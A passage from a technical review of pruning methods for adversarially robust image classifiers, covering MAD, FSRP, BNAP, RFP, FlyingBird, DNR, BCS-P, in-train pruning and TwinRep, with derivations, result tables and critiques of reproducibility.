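Here g is the gradient and H is the Hessian. At the end of training g should be close to zero, which leaves only the second term. Removing weight k alone means Δwₖ = −wₖ, so the predicted rise in the loss is:

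$$\Delta L_k = \frac{1}{2}\,w_k^2\,H_{kk}$$

This is the squared magnitude multiplied by the curvature of the loss, so a small weight can matter if the loss curves sharply around it. Optimal Brain Surgeon (1993) also adjusts the other weights to compensate for the removal, which replaces H_kk with 1/[H⁻¹]_kk.

Lee, Kim and Ro (2022), in *Masking Adversarial Damage*, argue that this doesn't carry over to the adversarial loss. Even an adversarially trained network misclassifies about half of the attacked images, so its gradient on them isn't close to zero. Their remedy is a soft mask, with entries anywhere between 0 and 1. For each attacked image, MAD takes 20 gradient steps to find the soft mask m* that minimises the adversarial loss. Near w ⊙ m* the gradient should be small, so MAD expands the loss around that point. The distance back to the trained weights is d = w ⊙ (1 − m*), which gives:

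$$L(w) - L(w \odot m^*) \approx \frac{1}{2}\,d^{\top} H\, d$$

Each weight's share of this sum is its adversarial saliency. MAD averages the saliencies over the training images, ranks all the weights in the network together, removes the lowest, and fine-tunes adversarially for 60 passes through the data.

The saliency formula gives the rise in loss when the weights return from their softly masked values to their trained ones, not the rise from removing a weight. Lee and colleagues instead interpret a high saliency as a sign that small changes to the weight easily flip predictions, and therefore that the network's robustness depends on it. A weight that the soft mask leaves at full strength has d = 0 and a saliency of zero, so MAD removes it early, however important it is to the network.

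The four weights from the earlier examples show the difference. The curvatures and soft masks here are hypothetical, and the example ignores interactions between weights.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Curvature | 0.2 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| Predicted cost of removal | 0.081 | 0.064 | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| Soft mask | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
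| MAD saliency | 0.0008 | 0.0230 | 0.0576 | 0.0025 |

When keeping two weights, magnitude pruning selects weights 1 and 2, Optimal Brain Damage selects 1 and 3, and MAD selects 2 and 3. MAD gives weight 1 the lowest saliency because the soft mask barely changed it. The rankings may be more similar in a trained network. If the soft mask shrinks most weights by similar fractions, MAD's saliency is roughly proportional to the increase in loss that Optimal Brain Damage predicts.

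### The block-wise approximation

For one of VGG-16's largest layers, with 2.36 million weights, the Hessian has 5.6 trillion entries. MAD replaces it with the Fisher matrix, the average product of the gradient with itself, and then uses the Kronecker-factored approximation (K-FAC). The gradient for a layer's weights is the gradient at the layer's output times the layer's input. If these two vary independently, the Fisher matrix splits into two much smaller ones:

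$$F \approx Z \otimes A$$

Z describes how the gradients at different output channels vary together, and A does the same for the inputs. In the layer above, A has 21 million entries and Z has 262,000. MAD simplifies further by setting all of Z to zero except its diagonal. That leaves a separate block for each filter i, whose total saliency is:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{2}\,Z_{ii}\; d_i^{\top} A\, d_i$$

Weight j in that filter gets the share ½ Z_ii d_ij (A dᵢ)_j. MAD can therefore account for two weights in the same filter that have similar effects, but it ignores interactions between filters.

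The approximation estimates curvature from gradients, but the soft mask is supposed to drive those gradients to zero. If the search fully succeeded on every image, the estimated curvature at that point would also be zero. MAD probably works because 20 steps leave some gradient and the ranking needs only relative values.

### MAD's results and attempts to reproduce them

Lee and colleagues compared the methods at 90 per cent sparsity with AutoAttack, at a budget of 8/255.

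| Network and dataset | Dense | Magnitude | ADMM | HYDRA | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 45.9 | 42.4 | 42.9 | 43.5 | 45.1 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 49.4 | 47.8 | 46.9 | 47.6 | 48.2 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 52.7 | 48.2 | 49.4 | 50.8 | 51.5 |
| VGG-16, SVHN | 48.5 | 48.2 | 46.9 | 47.5 | 50.8 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 50.5 | 51.6 | 48.7 | 51.0 | 53.2 |
| WideResNet-28-10, SVHN | 52.7 | 51.2 | 52.0 | 54.4 | 55.1 |

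MAD beats the next-best pruning method in every row, by 0.4 to 2.6 points. It also beats HYDRA by 0.9 to 2.7 points on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

Some of this lead may come from how much MAD removes from each layer. MAD ranks all the weights together, which protects the first layers because their saliencies are highest, whereas HYDRA and ADMM prune every layer equally. Piras and colleagues found that giving plain magnitude pruning LAMP's layer fractions, at the same sparsity on CIFAR-10, improved it by more than most of these margins.

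To check the ranking, Lee and colleagues pruned a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 at random and in reverse order of the ranking, then evaluated it with AutoAttack after fine-tuning.

| Weights removed first | 90% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 39.7 | 28.4 |
| Highest saliency | 38.7 | 30.1 |
| Lowest saliency (MAD) | 45.1 | 35.0 |

At 90 per cent sparsity, the saliency clearly helps identify which weights to keep. At 99 per cent, pruning in reverse order should keep only the least useful weights, yet it beats random pruning by 1.7 points of robust accuracy and 6.9 points of clean accuracy. Lee and colleagues don't explain this. The published numbers also contain at least two likely misprints. For example, MAD's accuracy at 99 per cent sparsity is listed as 60.0 per cent under the strong Carlini–Wagner attack, but only 43.0 per cent under the weaker, single-step FGSM.

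Other researchers have had trouble reproducing MAD. Zhao and Wressnegger couldn't fully reproduce it, so they compared HARP with the published numbers. At 90 per cent sparsity the two methods were about equal under PGD. At 99 per cent MAD's robustness dropped sharply, and HARP was about as robust with a tenth as many weights. Piras and colleagues ran the released code and fell about five points short on CIFAR-10. Comparing their AutoAttack results with the original ones helps to locate the problem.

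| Network and source | Dense | 90% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, original paper | 45.9 | 45.1 | 35.0 |
| VGG-16, benchmark | 40.3 | 39.8 | 25.9 |
| ResNet-18, original paper | 49.4 | 48.2 | – |
| ResNet-18, benchmark | 43.5 | 41.1 | 29.3 |

Most of the shortfall at 90 per cent sparsity was already present before pruning. The benchmark's dense networks were nearly six points less robust than the originals, and VGG-16 retained slightly more of its robustness after pruning, 99 per cent against 98. At 99 per cent sparsity, pruning also did worse, retaining 64 per cent of robustness against 76. At that level, MAD scored below plain magnitude pruning on both networks, by 1.6 points on VGG-16 and 0.8 on ResNet-18.

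On SVHN, Piras and colleagues had to change the training procedure but still couldn't fit a ResNet-18 at any of the three sparsities. They have asked for the original trained networks. MAD's advantage is credible only at moderate sparsity until someone reproduces the results at 99 per cent sparsity.

### Frequency, batch normalisation and gradient size

Several criteria for pruning filters use signs of fragility that take less computation to measure. *Robust filter pruning guided by deep frequency-features for edge intelligence* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced FSRP. This method uses the Fourier transform to split each filter's output into low frequencies, which describe smooth areas, and high frequencies, which describe fine texture and sharp edges. Qian and colleagues observed that robust networks rely mainly on the low frequencies of attacked images, so FSRP scores each filter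 by the ratio of low to high frequencies in its output and removes the lowest-scoring filters layer by layer. For a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with a pruning ratio of 90 per cent, they report a 14.1 per cent improvement in robust accuracy under AutoAttack. This improvement is relative, so it doesn't show how much of the dense network's robustness survived.

The link between high frequencies and attacks is plausible but incomplete. AIhub's *High frequency component helps explain the generalization of convolutional neural networks* (2020) connects high-frequency content to adversarial vulnerability, noting that smooth filters take in very little of it. The article also links this content to how well ordinary networks generalise, so removing it can discard useful information.

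*Fast Preemptive Robustification* (2026) suggests that high-frequency content isn't harmful in itself. Its defence sharpens images before an attacker gets them, which strengthens their high frequencies. This lowered the average success rate of untargeted attacks crafted on a single substitute network by 12.7 per cent, though the defence covers only attacks transferred from other networks.

BNAP, by Wei, Zhu and Xia (2021), in *Batch Normalization Assisted Adversarial Pruning*, uses batch normalisation, which standardises each channel's output and then multiplies it by a learned scale. According to Piras and colleagues, BNAP treats this scale as an indicator of the high-frequency components and multiplies it by the weights to get their importance. Batch normalisation is worth examining because Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2021), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases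 Adversarial Transferability*, describe it as raising accuracy but lowering robustness.

The scale is a limited measure of fragility, though, because it amplifies an attacker's disturbance and the useful signal by the same factor. Doubling all the weights of a filter also doubles their BNAP scores, even though it has almost no effect after standardisation.

*Robustness-Aware Filter Pruning for Robust Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Lim, Roh and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea without the usual adversarial training. Its method, RFP, first trains a network on a modified dataset designed to contain only features that attacks can't easily reverse. This gives the network some robustness without computing perturbations in every batch. RFP then removes the filters associated with the remaining non-robust features. Piras and colleagues classify its criterion as highest gradient magnitude,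 meaning that it removes the filters with the largest gradients first. RFP reached 52.1 per cent accuracy under attack, 3.8 per cent better than training on the modified dataset alone, and kept its clean accuracy.

A large gradient means that the loss is sensitive to a filter, but removing the filter could raise or lower the loss. Unlike gradient size, HYDRA's score updates keep the sign that distinguishes these cases.

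### Whether fragile features can be told from useful ones

The attacks that researchers used differ so much that the reported gains aren't equally credible.

| Method | Attacks in the original tests | AutoAttack result in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| ANP-VS | PGD with up to 1,000 steps, transfer | Not tested |
| MAD | FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner, AutoAttack | About five points below the paper on CIFAR-10 |
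| FSRP | FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack | Not tested |
| BNAP | PGD | Not tested |
| RFP | PGD | Not tested |

Pruning can appear to remove a weakness under one attack but not under a stronger one. MAD's pruned VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 was 1.6 points more robust than the dense network under PGD, but 0.8 points less robust under AutoAttack. On SVHN, MAD stayed 2.3 to 2.7 points ahead of the dense networks under AutoAttack. HYDRA also beat the dense network in that setting on two architectures, and magnitude pruning did on one, so the gain doesn't depend on finding fragile weights. Extra training or less overfitting could explain it.

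The evidence that pruning alone makes ordinary networks robust is weaker still. *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports that removing filters or whole layers makes networks such as ResNet-56 more robust without hurting clean accuracy, but Piras and colleagues consider the result unreliable because the test used only single-step FGSM. In contrast, *Adaptive Pruning with Module Robustness Sensitivity* (2024) describes pruning as damaging the decision boundary and making sparse networks easier to attack.

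The hardest test of a defence is an adaptive attack, which is designed to defeat that particular defence. An earlier defence, *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018), randomly removes some of a pretrained network's activations (the outputs of its units) and scales up the rest. It needs no fine-tuning, but Madaan and colleagues list it among the defences that later attacks broke.

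PGD and AutoAttack already adapt to a fixed pruned network to some extent because they follow its gradients. For example, if FSRP leaves a network more sensitive to low frequencies, these attacks can exploit that sensitivity. ANP-VS should also be tested with a more specific attack, such as one that maximises the change in its hidden features, because its suppression term was trained only on perturbations that PGD found by raising the classification loss.

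Even if vulnerability could be measured perfectly, it would be the wrong pruning criterion on its own. In the earlier linear classifier, a feature's worst-case contribution under attack is its clean contribution minus the most that an attacker can remove. Suppose one feature contributes 0.60, of which an attack can remove 0.30, and another contributes 0.05, which an attack can reduce by 0.10. The first is three times as vulnerable, but it still contributes 0.30 in the worst case, while the second contributes −0.05. Pruning the more vulnerable feature would remove the first and keep the second. The robust loss accounts for both clean contribution and vulnerability, which is probably why ANP-VS's mask helps more than its suppression term.

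Research on suppressing channels without removing them supports the same conclusion. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that adversarial training brings the channel activations of attacked images closer to those of clean ones, but leaves channels that count against the correct prediction too active. More active channels usually support the prediction more in classes that the network defends well, but not in poorly defended ones, so activity alone doesn't identify the useful channels. Their method, CIFS, therefore selects which channels to suppress for each image based on their relevance to the prediction.

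*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes a later approach that separates robust from non-robust features and adjusts the non-robust ones, because they may still contain useful information. A pruning mask can't make such adjustments because it is the same for every image and removes a feature completely, even for images where the feature would have helped.

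## Pruning while the network is being trained

HYDRA, HARP and MAD start from a dense, adversarially trained network and need a second run to fine-tune the weights they keep. Other methods learn the weights and the mask together in one adversarial training run. Most of these keep the network sparse from the start and repeatedly change which weights are in use. ATMC is similar, but the weights it removes return less easily.

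### Removing and restoring weights

Researchers first developed the procedure for ordinary networks. With adversarial training it goes like this:

1. Choose a sparse mask, often at random, and give the kept weights their starting values.
2. Train these weights adversarially for a while, running PGD against the masked network.
3. Remove some of the kept weights.
4. Restore the same number of removed weights, usually with a starting value of zero.
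5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with smaller and smaller exchanges, then finish training with a fixed mask.

*Always-Sparse Training by Growing Connections with Guided Stochastic Exploration* (2024) illustrates one exchange in a layer with nine possible connections, four of which are active, with weights of −0.48, −0.14, −0.46 and 0.73. The exchange removes the connection whose weight is smallest in magnitude, −0.14, and adds one elsewhere with a weight of 0.00. The new connection has no effect until training changes its weight.

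This starting value also determines which weights are worth restoring. If weight j starts at zero and takes one gradient step of size η, the robust loss R changes by approximately:

$$\Delta R \approx -\eta\left(\frac{\partial R}{\partial w_j}\right)^2$$

Changing the weight with the largest gradient lowers the loss fastest. HYDRA multiplies the gradient by the weight because it restores each weight to its pretrained value.

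Five methods in the survey by Piras and colleagues prune during training, but they don't all follow this procedure.

| Method | Network at the start | What it removes | What it restores |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlyingBird | Sparse | Smallest weights | Weights with the largest gradients |
| DNR | Sparse | Smallest weights | Weights with the largest average recent gradients |
| BCS-P | Sparse | Weights that training pushes through zero | Random weights |
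| In-train pruning | Dense | Weights whose learned score falls too low | Weights whose score rises again |
| TwinRep | Dense | Smallest weights, once | Nothing |

All five methods need only one training run and don't have to start from a robust network. Only the first three keep the network small throughout training, which matters if the training device is also short of memory.

### FlyingBird: magnitude out, gradient in

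*Sparsity Winning Twice* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduces FlyingBird, which applies the removal and restoration rules of *Rigging the Lottery* to adversarial training. FlyingBird starts from a random mask and exchanges weights every 2,000 training steps, or roughly every six passes through CIFAR-10. The first exchange replaces half of the kept weights, and the share then falls gradually towards zero. A full run of 200 passes allows about 35 exchanges.

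The interval matters because a restored weight starts at zero and must grow larger than the smallest of the other weights before the next removal. Chen and colleagues tested intervals from 100 to 10,000 steps on a variant of the method. Robust accuracy was highest at 2,000 steps, but it varied by only about one point across all the intervals tested.

The next table shows robust accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under PGD with 20 steps. "Best" is the version of the network that did best on validation images during training, and "final" is the network at the end of training.

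| Method | 80% sparsity, best | 80% sparsity, final | 90% sparsity, best | 90% sparsity, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random fixed mask | 49.3 | 44.0 | 47.1 | 45.0 |
| Random fixed mask, better layer fractions | 51.1 | 46.7 | 49.7 | 48.1 |
| Magnitude pruning, then retraining | 50.2 | 45.0 | 49.3 | 46.1 |
| FlyingBird | 51.6 | 46.4 | 51.0 | 48.1 |

The dense network scored 51.1 per cent at its best and 43.6 at the end, losing 7.5 points to robust overfitting. FlyingBird at 90 per cent sparsity lost only 2.9. Its best score matched the dense network's, and its final score was 4.5 points higher. Sparsity of any kind gives much of this protection. The random fixed mask lost only 2.1 points at 90 per cent sparsity, though its peak was lower.

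The second row of the table is the most useful comparison for FlyingBird because it uses the same layer fractions that FlyingBird starts from. These fractions come from ideal gas quotas, a formula based on an analogy with physics. At 90 per cent sparsity, FlyingBird's best result is 3.9 points above the plain random mask. Better layer fractions account for 2.7 of those points, and moving the connections accounts for the other 1.2. The advantage from moving the connections disappears by the end of training.

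The exchanges also don't fully make up for a poor initial division of sparsity among the layers. When Chen and colleagues started the variant FlyingBird+ with uniform layer sparsity, its best robust accuracy was 49.1 per cent, compared with 50.9 when it started from ideal gas quotas and 51.3 when it started from SNIP, a method that uses gradients to prune an untrained network.

FlyingBird+ also adjusts the sparsity. It removes more weights than it restores if the gap between training and test robustness has widened in most of the last five passes, and restores more than it removes if the validation loss has stopped changing in most of them. The nominal sparsity is therefore only a starting point. At a nominal 90 per cent, the finished network needed less than half the computation of FlyingBird's. Its best accuracy was almost the same, and its final accuracy was 1.2 points higher.

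Chen and colleagues found that, at 90 per cent sparsity, the whole FlyingBird procedure needed 18 per cent as many arithmetic operations as one dense adversarial training run. Magnitude pruning with retraining needed 114 per cent, because it begins with a dense run. The time saved by FlyingBird would be smaller than these counts suggest, because ordinary processors can't skip scattered zeros efficiently.

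### DNR: averaged gradients and a moving anchor

Dynamic network rewiring (DNR) uses momentum, a running average of the gradients over many batches, rather than the gradient from one batch, which depends on the few images in it and on the perturbations that PGD happened to find. *A Tunable Robust Pruning Framework Through Dynamic Network Rewiring of DNNs* (Kundu, Nazemi and colleagues, 2020) took this rule from an earlier method for ordinary networks.

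After each pass through the data, DNR removes the smallest weights in each layer, then restores weights to each layer in proportion to its share of the momentum. If two layers each lose 100 weights and the first accounts for 70 per cent of the momentum, the first gets 140 weights back and the second gets 60. Within each layer, DNR restores the removed weights with the largest momentum. The user sets only the overall sparsity, and the fraction of weights kept in each layer adjusts during training.

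The loss combines clean and perturbed images, with a penalty borrowed from ADMM:

$$\beta\left[L(\theta \odot m, x, y) + \frac{\rho}{2}\sum_l \|\theta_l \odot m_l - z_l\|_2^2\right] + (1-\beta)\,L(\theta \odot m, x^{\text{adv}}, y)$$

Kundu and colleagues set β to 0.5, giving clean and perturbed images equal weight, and used only the clean loss for the first five passes.

DNR's penalty is less like ADMM's than it looks. ADMM's penalty pulls surplus weights towards zero. DNR resets z to the current masked weights at the start of each pass, so its penalty only discourages weights from drifting during that pass, and the mask alone keeps the network sparse.

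The penalty is also very weak. With the published settings, it would shrink even a weight that had grown from zero during the pass only a tenth as strongly as ordinary weight decay, the usual small penalty on squared weights. Yet adding it raised robust accuracy by 2.6 points on VGG-16 and 2.0 on ResNet-18 at 95 per cent sparsity. Kundu and colleagues gave no standard deviations and selected each network by its clean accuracy on the test images, so part of these gains may be due to chance.

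The comparison with ADMM on CIFAR-10 is stronger evidence for DNR's automatic layer fractions, but the table gives robust accuracy under PGD with only seven steps, which is a weak test.

| Method | Sparsity | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADMM, nearly uniform layers | 95% | 32.9 | 42.2 |
| ADMM, chosen layer fractions | 93–94% | 40.6 | 46.6 |
| DNR | 95% | 43.2 | 47.4 |

Choosing better layer fractions improved ADMM by 7.7 and 4.4 points. DNR beat this improved version by 2.6 and 0.8 points, at slightly higher sparsity. Its main practical benefit is finding suitable fractions without a separate search.

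### BCS-P: sampling connections

BCS-P, from Özdenizci and Legenstein's *Training Adversarially Robust Sparse Networks via Bayesian Connectivity Sampling*, restores weights at random and relies on training to reject the bad ones. The method was inspired by the brain, which functions stably although its connections keep changing.

Each possible connection i has a fixed sign sᵢ and a trainable magnitude cᵢ. The network uses the weight sᵢcᵢ as long as cᵢ is positive. If training pushes cᵢ below zero, the connection disappears and BCS-P activates another at random, so the total number of connections stays the same.

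The method treats the magnitudes as random quantities. A prior distribution p(c) favours sparse networks, and the robust loss R takes the place of the negative log-likelihood, which measures how badly a network fits the data. Together they define a posterior distribution over sparse networks. BCS-P draws samples from it with Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise:

$$c \leftarrow c + \eta\left(\nabla \log p(c) - \nabla R(c)\right) + \sqrt{2\eta}\;\nu$$

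Here ν is noise drawn from a normal distribution. The prior reduces magnitudes, the robust loss increases the useful ones, and the noise allows training to explore alternatives.

Unlike magnitude pruning, this rule keeps a connection with a magnitude of 0.01 if training on the robust loss is increasing it, and removes one with a magnitude of 0.05 if the updates keep shrinking it. Connections with small magnitudes are still more likely to be removed because they don't have to shrink as much. Each connection's sign is fixed, so its weight can't change from positive to negative during training.

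To test whether moving connections during training matters, Özdenizci and Legenstein trained two kinds of network with fixed masks. Both had random connections, but in the second kind the number in each layer matched the final BCS-P network. They concluded that robust sparse training works because the connections move. For FlyingBird at 90 per cent sparsity, however, the fraction of connections kept in each layer contributed more than moving them did.

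BCS-P did well against HYDRA and ADMM, two methods that start from a dense robust network. *Learning Adversarially Robust Sparse Networks via Weight Reparameterization* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) compared them at 99 per cent sparsity on CIFAR-10, using standard adversarial training. On VGG-16, BCS-P scored 42.1 per cent, HYDRA 37.9 and ADMM 34.1. Sehwag and colleagues had reported the HYDRA and ADMM figures under PGD. On ResNet-34, BCS-P and HYDRA were almost equal, and on WideResNet-34-10, HYDRA led by 51.1 per cent to 49.9.

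The method also works with TRADES, MART and other forms of adversarial training, so a single run can benefit from a better robust loss, as a staged procedure can. Its weakness is that it can leave the first layer almost empty at extreme sparsity. Piras and colleagues couldn't get the released code to run on the networks in their benchmark.

### In-train pruning: scores that change along with the weights

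Vemparala, Fasfous and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robust Model Compression using In-Train Pruning*, learn an importance score for every weight, as HYDRA does, but train the weights at the same time. HYDRA ranks the scores and keeps a fixed number. In-train pruning compares each score M with a threshold:

$$m = \operatorname{round}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

A weight is used only while its score is positive, so a pruned weight returns if its score becomes positive again. The straight-through estimator passes the gradient through the rounding step.

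Training starts with every weight in use. On each batch, a single FGSM step from a random starting point produces the perturbed images, which takes much less computation than PGD. The mask begins to change after 20 passes and stays fixed after 240, leaving 60 passes to train the final network. In between, an extra term in the loss pushes the scores down until the network is small enough:

$$L_{\text{HW}} = \max\left(\frac{C}{C_0} - \psi^*,\; 0\right)$$

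C is the number of operations the pruned network needs, C₀ is the number for the dense network, and ψ* is the target fraction.

Counting operations instead of weights changes which layers shrink. A convolutional weight is used in one multiplication at every position in its layer's output. In ResNet-20, a small network for CIFAR-10, the early layers have 32 × 32 positions and the last ones have 8 × 8. Removing an early weight therefore saves 16 times as many operations as removing one from the last layers, and the extra term pushes its score down 16 times as hard. Counting operations suits a processor with limited speed, but HARP and MAD both found the early layers especially worth keeping for robustness.

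The tanh can also make early decisions hard to reverse. Its gradient is largest at a score of zero, and at a score of 2 or −2 it is only 7 per cent as large. Vemparala and colleagues added a penalty to stop scores from becoming too large early in training.

The results for single weights are modest. Vemparala and colleagues compared the method with a reinforcement-learning agent that prunes a trained network, with a target of 30 per cent of the original operations. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under twenty-step PGD.

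| Network | Dense | Agent, then fine-tuning | In-train pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 81.5 / 40.7 | 79.1 / 40.4 | 78.4 / 38.6 |
| ResNet-56 | 84.0 / 38.5 | 83.9 / 41.0 | 83.2 / 38.6 |

The agent did better in every comparison here, though in-train pruning is more useful when it removes whole channels. Vemparala and colleagues report 53.4 per cent robust accuracy for a ResNet-56 with 130,000 weights, 14 percentage points more than ATMC at a similar size. Both figures come from PGD attacks with seven small steps. None of the ResNet-56 networks in the table above exceeds 41 per cent under twenty steps, so the 53.4 per cent is probably far too high.

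### TwinRep: splitting each weight into two factors

TwinRep, the method of Li and colleagues, replaces each weight w with the product of two trainable numbers, a and b. It trains both factors adversarially with ordinary weight decay. After 30 of the 100 passes, it keeps the products with the largest absolute values and permanently removes the rest. At the end it multiplies the factors together, so the finished network has the same form as any other sparse network. The extra arithmetic is negligible, and at a batch size of 128 training takes 1.22 times as much memory.

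Splitting a weight in two may seem pointless, since a product can represent nothing that a single weight can't. The difference comes from the weight decay. With strength λ, it adds λ(a² + b²)/2 to the loss for each weight. The square of |a| − |b| can't be negative, so:

$$\frac{a^2 + b^2}{2} \;\ge\; |a|\,|b| = |w|$$

The two sides are equal only when |a| = |b|. For example, the factors 0.9 and 0.1 give a weight of 0.09 at a penalty of 0.41, before multiplying by λ. The factors 0.3 and 0.3 give the same weight at a penalty of 0.09. Since every weight can use its cheapest pair of factors, the two problems below have the same minimum:

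$$\min_{a,b}\; R(a \odot b) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\|a\|_2^2 + \|b\|_2^2\right) \;=\; \min_{w}\; R(w) + \lambda\|w\|_1$$

Weight decay on the factors therefore acts as an ℓ1 penalty on the weights, like the one in Lasso. Training also moves the factors towards equal size. If g is the gradient of the robust loss with respect to w, the gradients for a and b are gb and ga. In the limit of small steps, these terms cancel in the difference between the squares:

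$$\frac{d}{dt}(a^2 - b^2) = -2\lambda\,(a^2 - b^2)$$

Li and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They noted that one step of decay turns ab into (1 − λ)²ab, which is about (1 − 2λ)w, and called this equivalent to decay on the original weight. The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out the robust loss. When the factors have equal size, a full training step with step size η changes the weight by approximately:

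$$\Delta w \approx -2\eta\,|w|\left(g + \lambda\operatorname{sign}(w)\right)$$

As a weight shrinks in TwinRep, the decay and the influence of the robust loss weaken by the same factor. Li and colleagues used λ = 0.0002, so the robust loss must have a gradient of 0.0002 to hold a weight steady, whether the weight is 0.9 or 0.01. With ordinary weight decay, a gradient of 0.00018 would hold the first and 0.000002 the second. Ordinary decay therefore leaves many small weights in place, while TwinRep drives a weight towards zero unless the robust loss has an opposing gradient of at least 0.0002.

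TwinRep's penalty doesn't fade as the classifier becomes confident, unlike the ℓ1 penalty that adversarial training adds in a linear classifier. It also makes magnitude a better guide to which weights to prune, because a weight stays large only if shrinking it would increase the robust loss enough to offset the penalty.

The derivation casts doubt on two of Li and colleagues' explanations. With weight decay, TwinRep replaces a squared penalty with an ℓ1 penalty, so it doesn't leave the training objective unchanged, as they write. The factored network also can't represent any classifier that the original couldn't, which makes the doubled number of trainable parameters a doubtful reason for the extra robustness. One of their own experiments fits the ℓ1 explanation better, because it shows that the factors have to be present during training to have an effect. When they multiplied the factors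 together before training, the weights started unusually small, but adversarial training brought both the weights and the accuracy close to those of an ordinary network.

A drawback of the multiplicative form is that its step is proportional to |w|, so a weight near zero can barely grow again, even if growing it would greatly reduce the robust loss. FlyingBird's restoration rule selects such weights.

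### How much TwinRep gains

The cleanest test compares the same network, trained on the same schedule, with and without the factors. On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, splitting the weights raised robust accuracy from 48.2 to 49.3 per cent at 90 per cent sparsity, and from 40.5 to 47.1 at 99 per cent. On Tiny-ImageNet at 99 per cent sparsity, robust accuracy rose from 12.6 to 17.6. In the dense CIFAR-10 network, it fell from 51.1 to 50.0. Li and colleagues also trained a factored VGG-16 to the end and then removed 99 per cent of its weights without any fine-tuning. It stayed robust, while the same pruning greatly reduced the robustness of an ordinary network.

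They tested their main networks with FGSM, PGD with 50 and 100 steps, the Brendel and Bethge attack, AutoAttack, and Square Attack on its own. The table gives the AutoAttack results at a budget of 8/255. All methods used TRADES and, on CIFAR-10, 500,000 extra images.

| Network and dataset | Sparsity | HYDRA | BCS-P | TwinRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 45.5 | 45.0 | 47.1 |
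| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 99% | 37.2 | 37.4 | 42.1 |
| WideResNet-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 90% | 51.7 | 49.8 | 51.7 |
| WideResNet-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 99% | 42.8 | 40.2 | 42.9 |
| VGG-16, SVHN | 90% | 45.5 | 44.9 | 46.1 |
| VGG-16, SVHN | 99% | 38.8 | 40.8 | 44.2 |
| WideResNet-28-4, SVHN | 90% | 30.6 | 47.0 | 53.9 |
| WideResNet-28-4, SVHN | 99% | 26.7 | 45.8 | 45.8 |

TwinRep leads by a wide margin on VGG-16 at 99 per cent sparsity but has no lead on the WideResNet for CIFAR-10. The biggest gaps, on the WideResNet for SVHN, arise mainly because HYDRA failed there. At 90 per cent sparsity, HYDRA's network scored 88.8 per cent under FGSM but 30.6 per cent under AutoAttack, so it had learned to resist single-step attacks without becoming robust. BCS-P also loses much of its advantage in this table. With TRADES, it matches HYDRA on VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 but trails it on the WideResNet.

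### Why plain magnitude can be enough

FlyingBird removes the weights with the smallest magnitudes. Magnitude pruning uses the same rule and performed far worse than HYDRA, yet FlyingBird ranks with HARP at the top of Piras and colleagues' benchmark. Although FlyingBird's removal score does not measure robustness, training on the robust loss changes the weights between removals, and the gradients of that loss determine which removed weights are restored.

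Training can correct the ranking of weights by magnitude. In the earlier linear example, adversarial training shrinks the harmful weight of 8 and enlarges the useful weight of 0.5. With a step size of 1, and while the loss is still steep, the useful weight is larger after 27 steps, so pruning by magnitude then keeps the right one. Pruning only once, at the start, would have permanently kept the harmful weight. FlyingBird prunes many times, with thousands of training steps before each round, and can restore weights it removed wrongly.

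Restoring some pruned weights may matter more than which ones are restored. BCS-P picks them at random and still beat HYDRA on several networks under standard adversarial training. Random choice can work because training soon removes the restored weights that don't help reduce the robust loss. Using gradients to choose weights should find useful ones sooner, which matters more when the network can keep only a few.

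Chen and colleagues' other method, RobustBird, provides more evidence that the mask does not have to come from a robustness score. It trains a network briefly, takes the magnitude mask once the mask stops changing much from one pass to the next, and then trains the sparse network adversarially. On CIFAR-100 at 90 and 95 per cent sparsity, masks from ordinary training gave up to 1.27 points more robust accuracy than masks from adversarial training. Madaan and colleagues found little benefit from a mask learned without attacks, but they removed whole filters and learned the mask differently.

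Importance scores can still help, and HYDRA's are most valuable when the pretrained weights are fixed and the method has to choose among them. FlyingBird also benefits from good layer fractions, which improved every older method on CIFAR-10. A direct comparison of the two removal rules would keep FlyingBird's schedule and layer fractions and only replace magnitude with HYDRA's product of weight and gradient.

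## Removing channels or removing single weights

Removing whole filters makes a network faster on almost any device, but it usually reduces accuracy more than removing single weights does. Removing single weights saves little time without special hardware or software that skips the zeroed weights. Of the 26 methods in Piras and colleagues' survey, 21 can remove single weights and 13 can remove filters or similar structures.

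### What disappears with a filter

Each filter in a convolutional layer produces one output channel, and every filter in the next layer has a slice of weights for that channel. Removing a filter removes its channel and makes those slices useless, so Ye and colleagues treat filter pruning and channel pruning as essentially the same thing.

The second layer of VGG-16 has 64 filters, each with 64 channels of 3 by 3 weights. Removing one filter deletes its 576 weights. It also deletes nine weights from each of the 128 filters in the third layer, another 1,152, for a total of 1,728.

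| | Original weights | Half the filters removed from layer 2 only | Half the filters removed from every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 | 36,864 | 18,432 | 9,216 |
| Layer 3 | 73,728 | 36,864 | 18,432 |

Keeping a fraction f of the filters in every layer keeps about f² of the weights and f² of the multiplications. Removing half the filters therefore leaves about a quarter of the weights, and removing 90 per cent of them leaves about 1 per cent.

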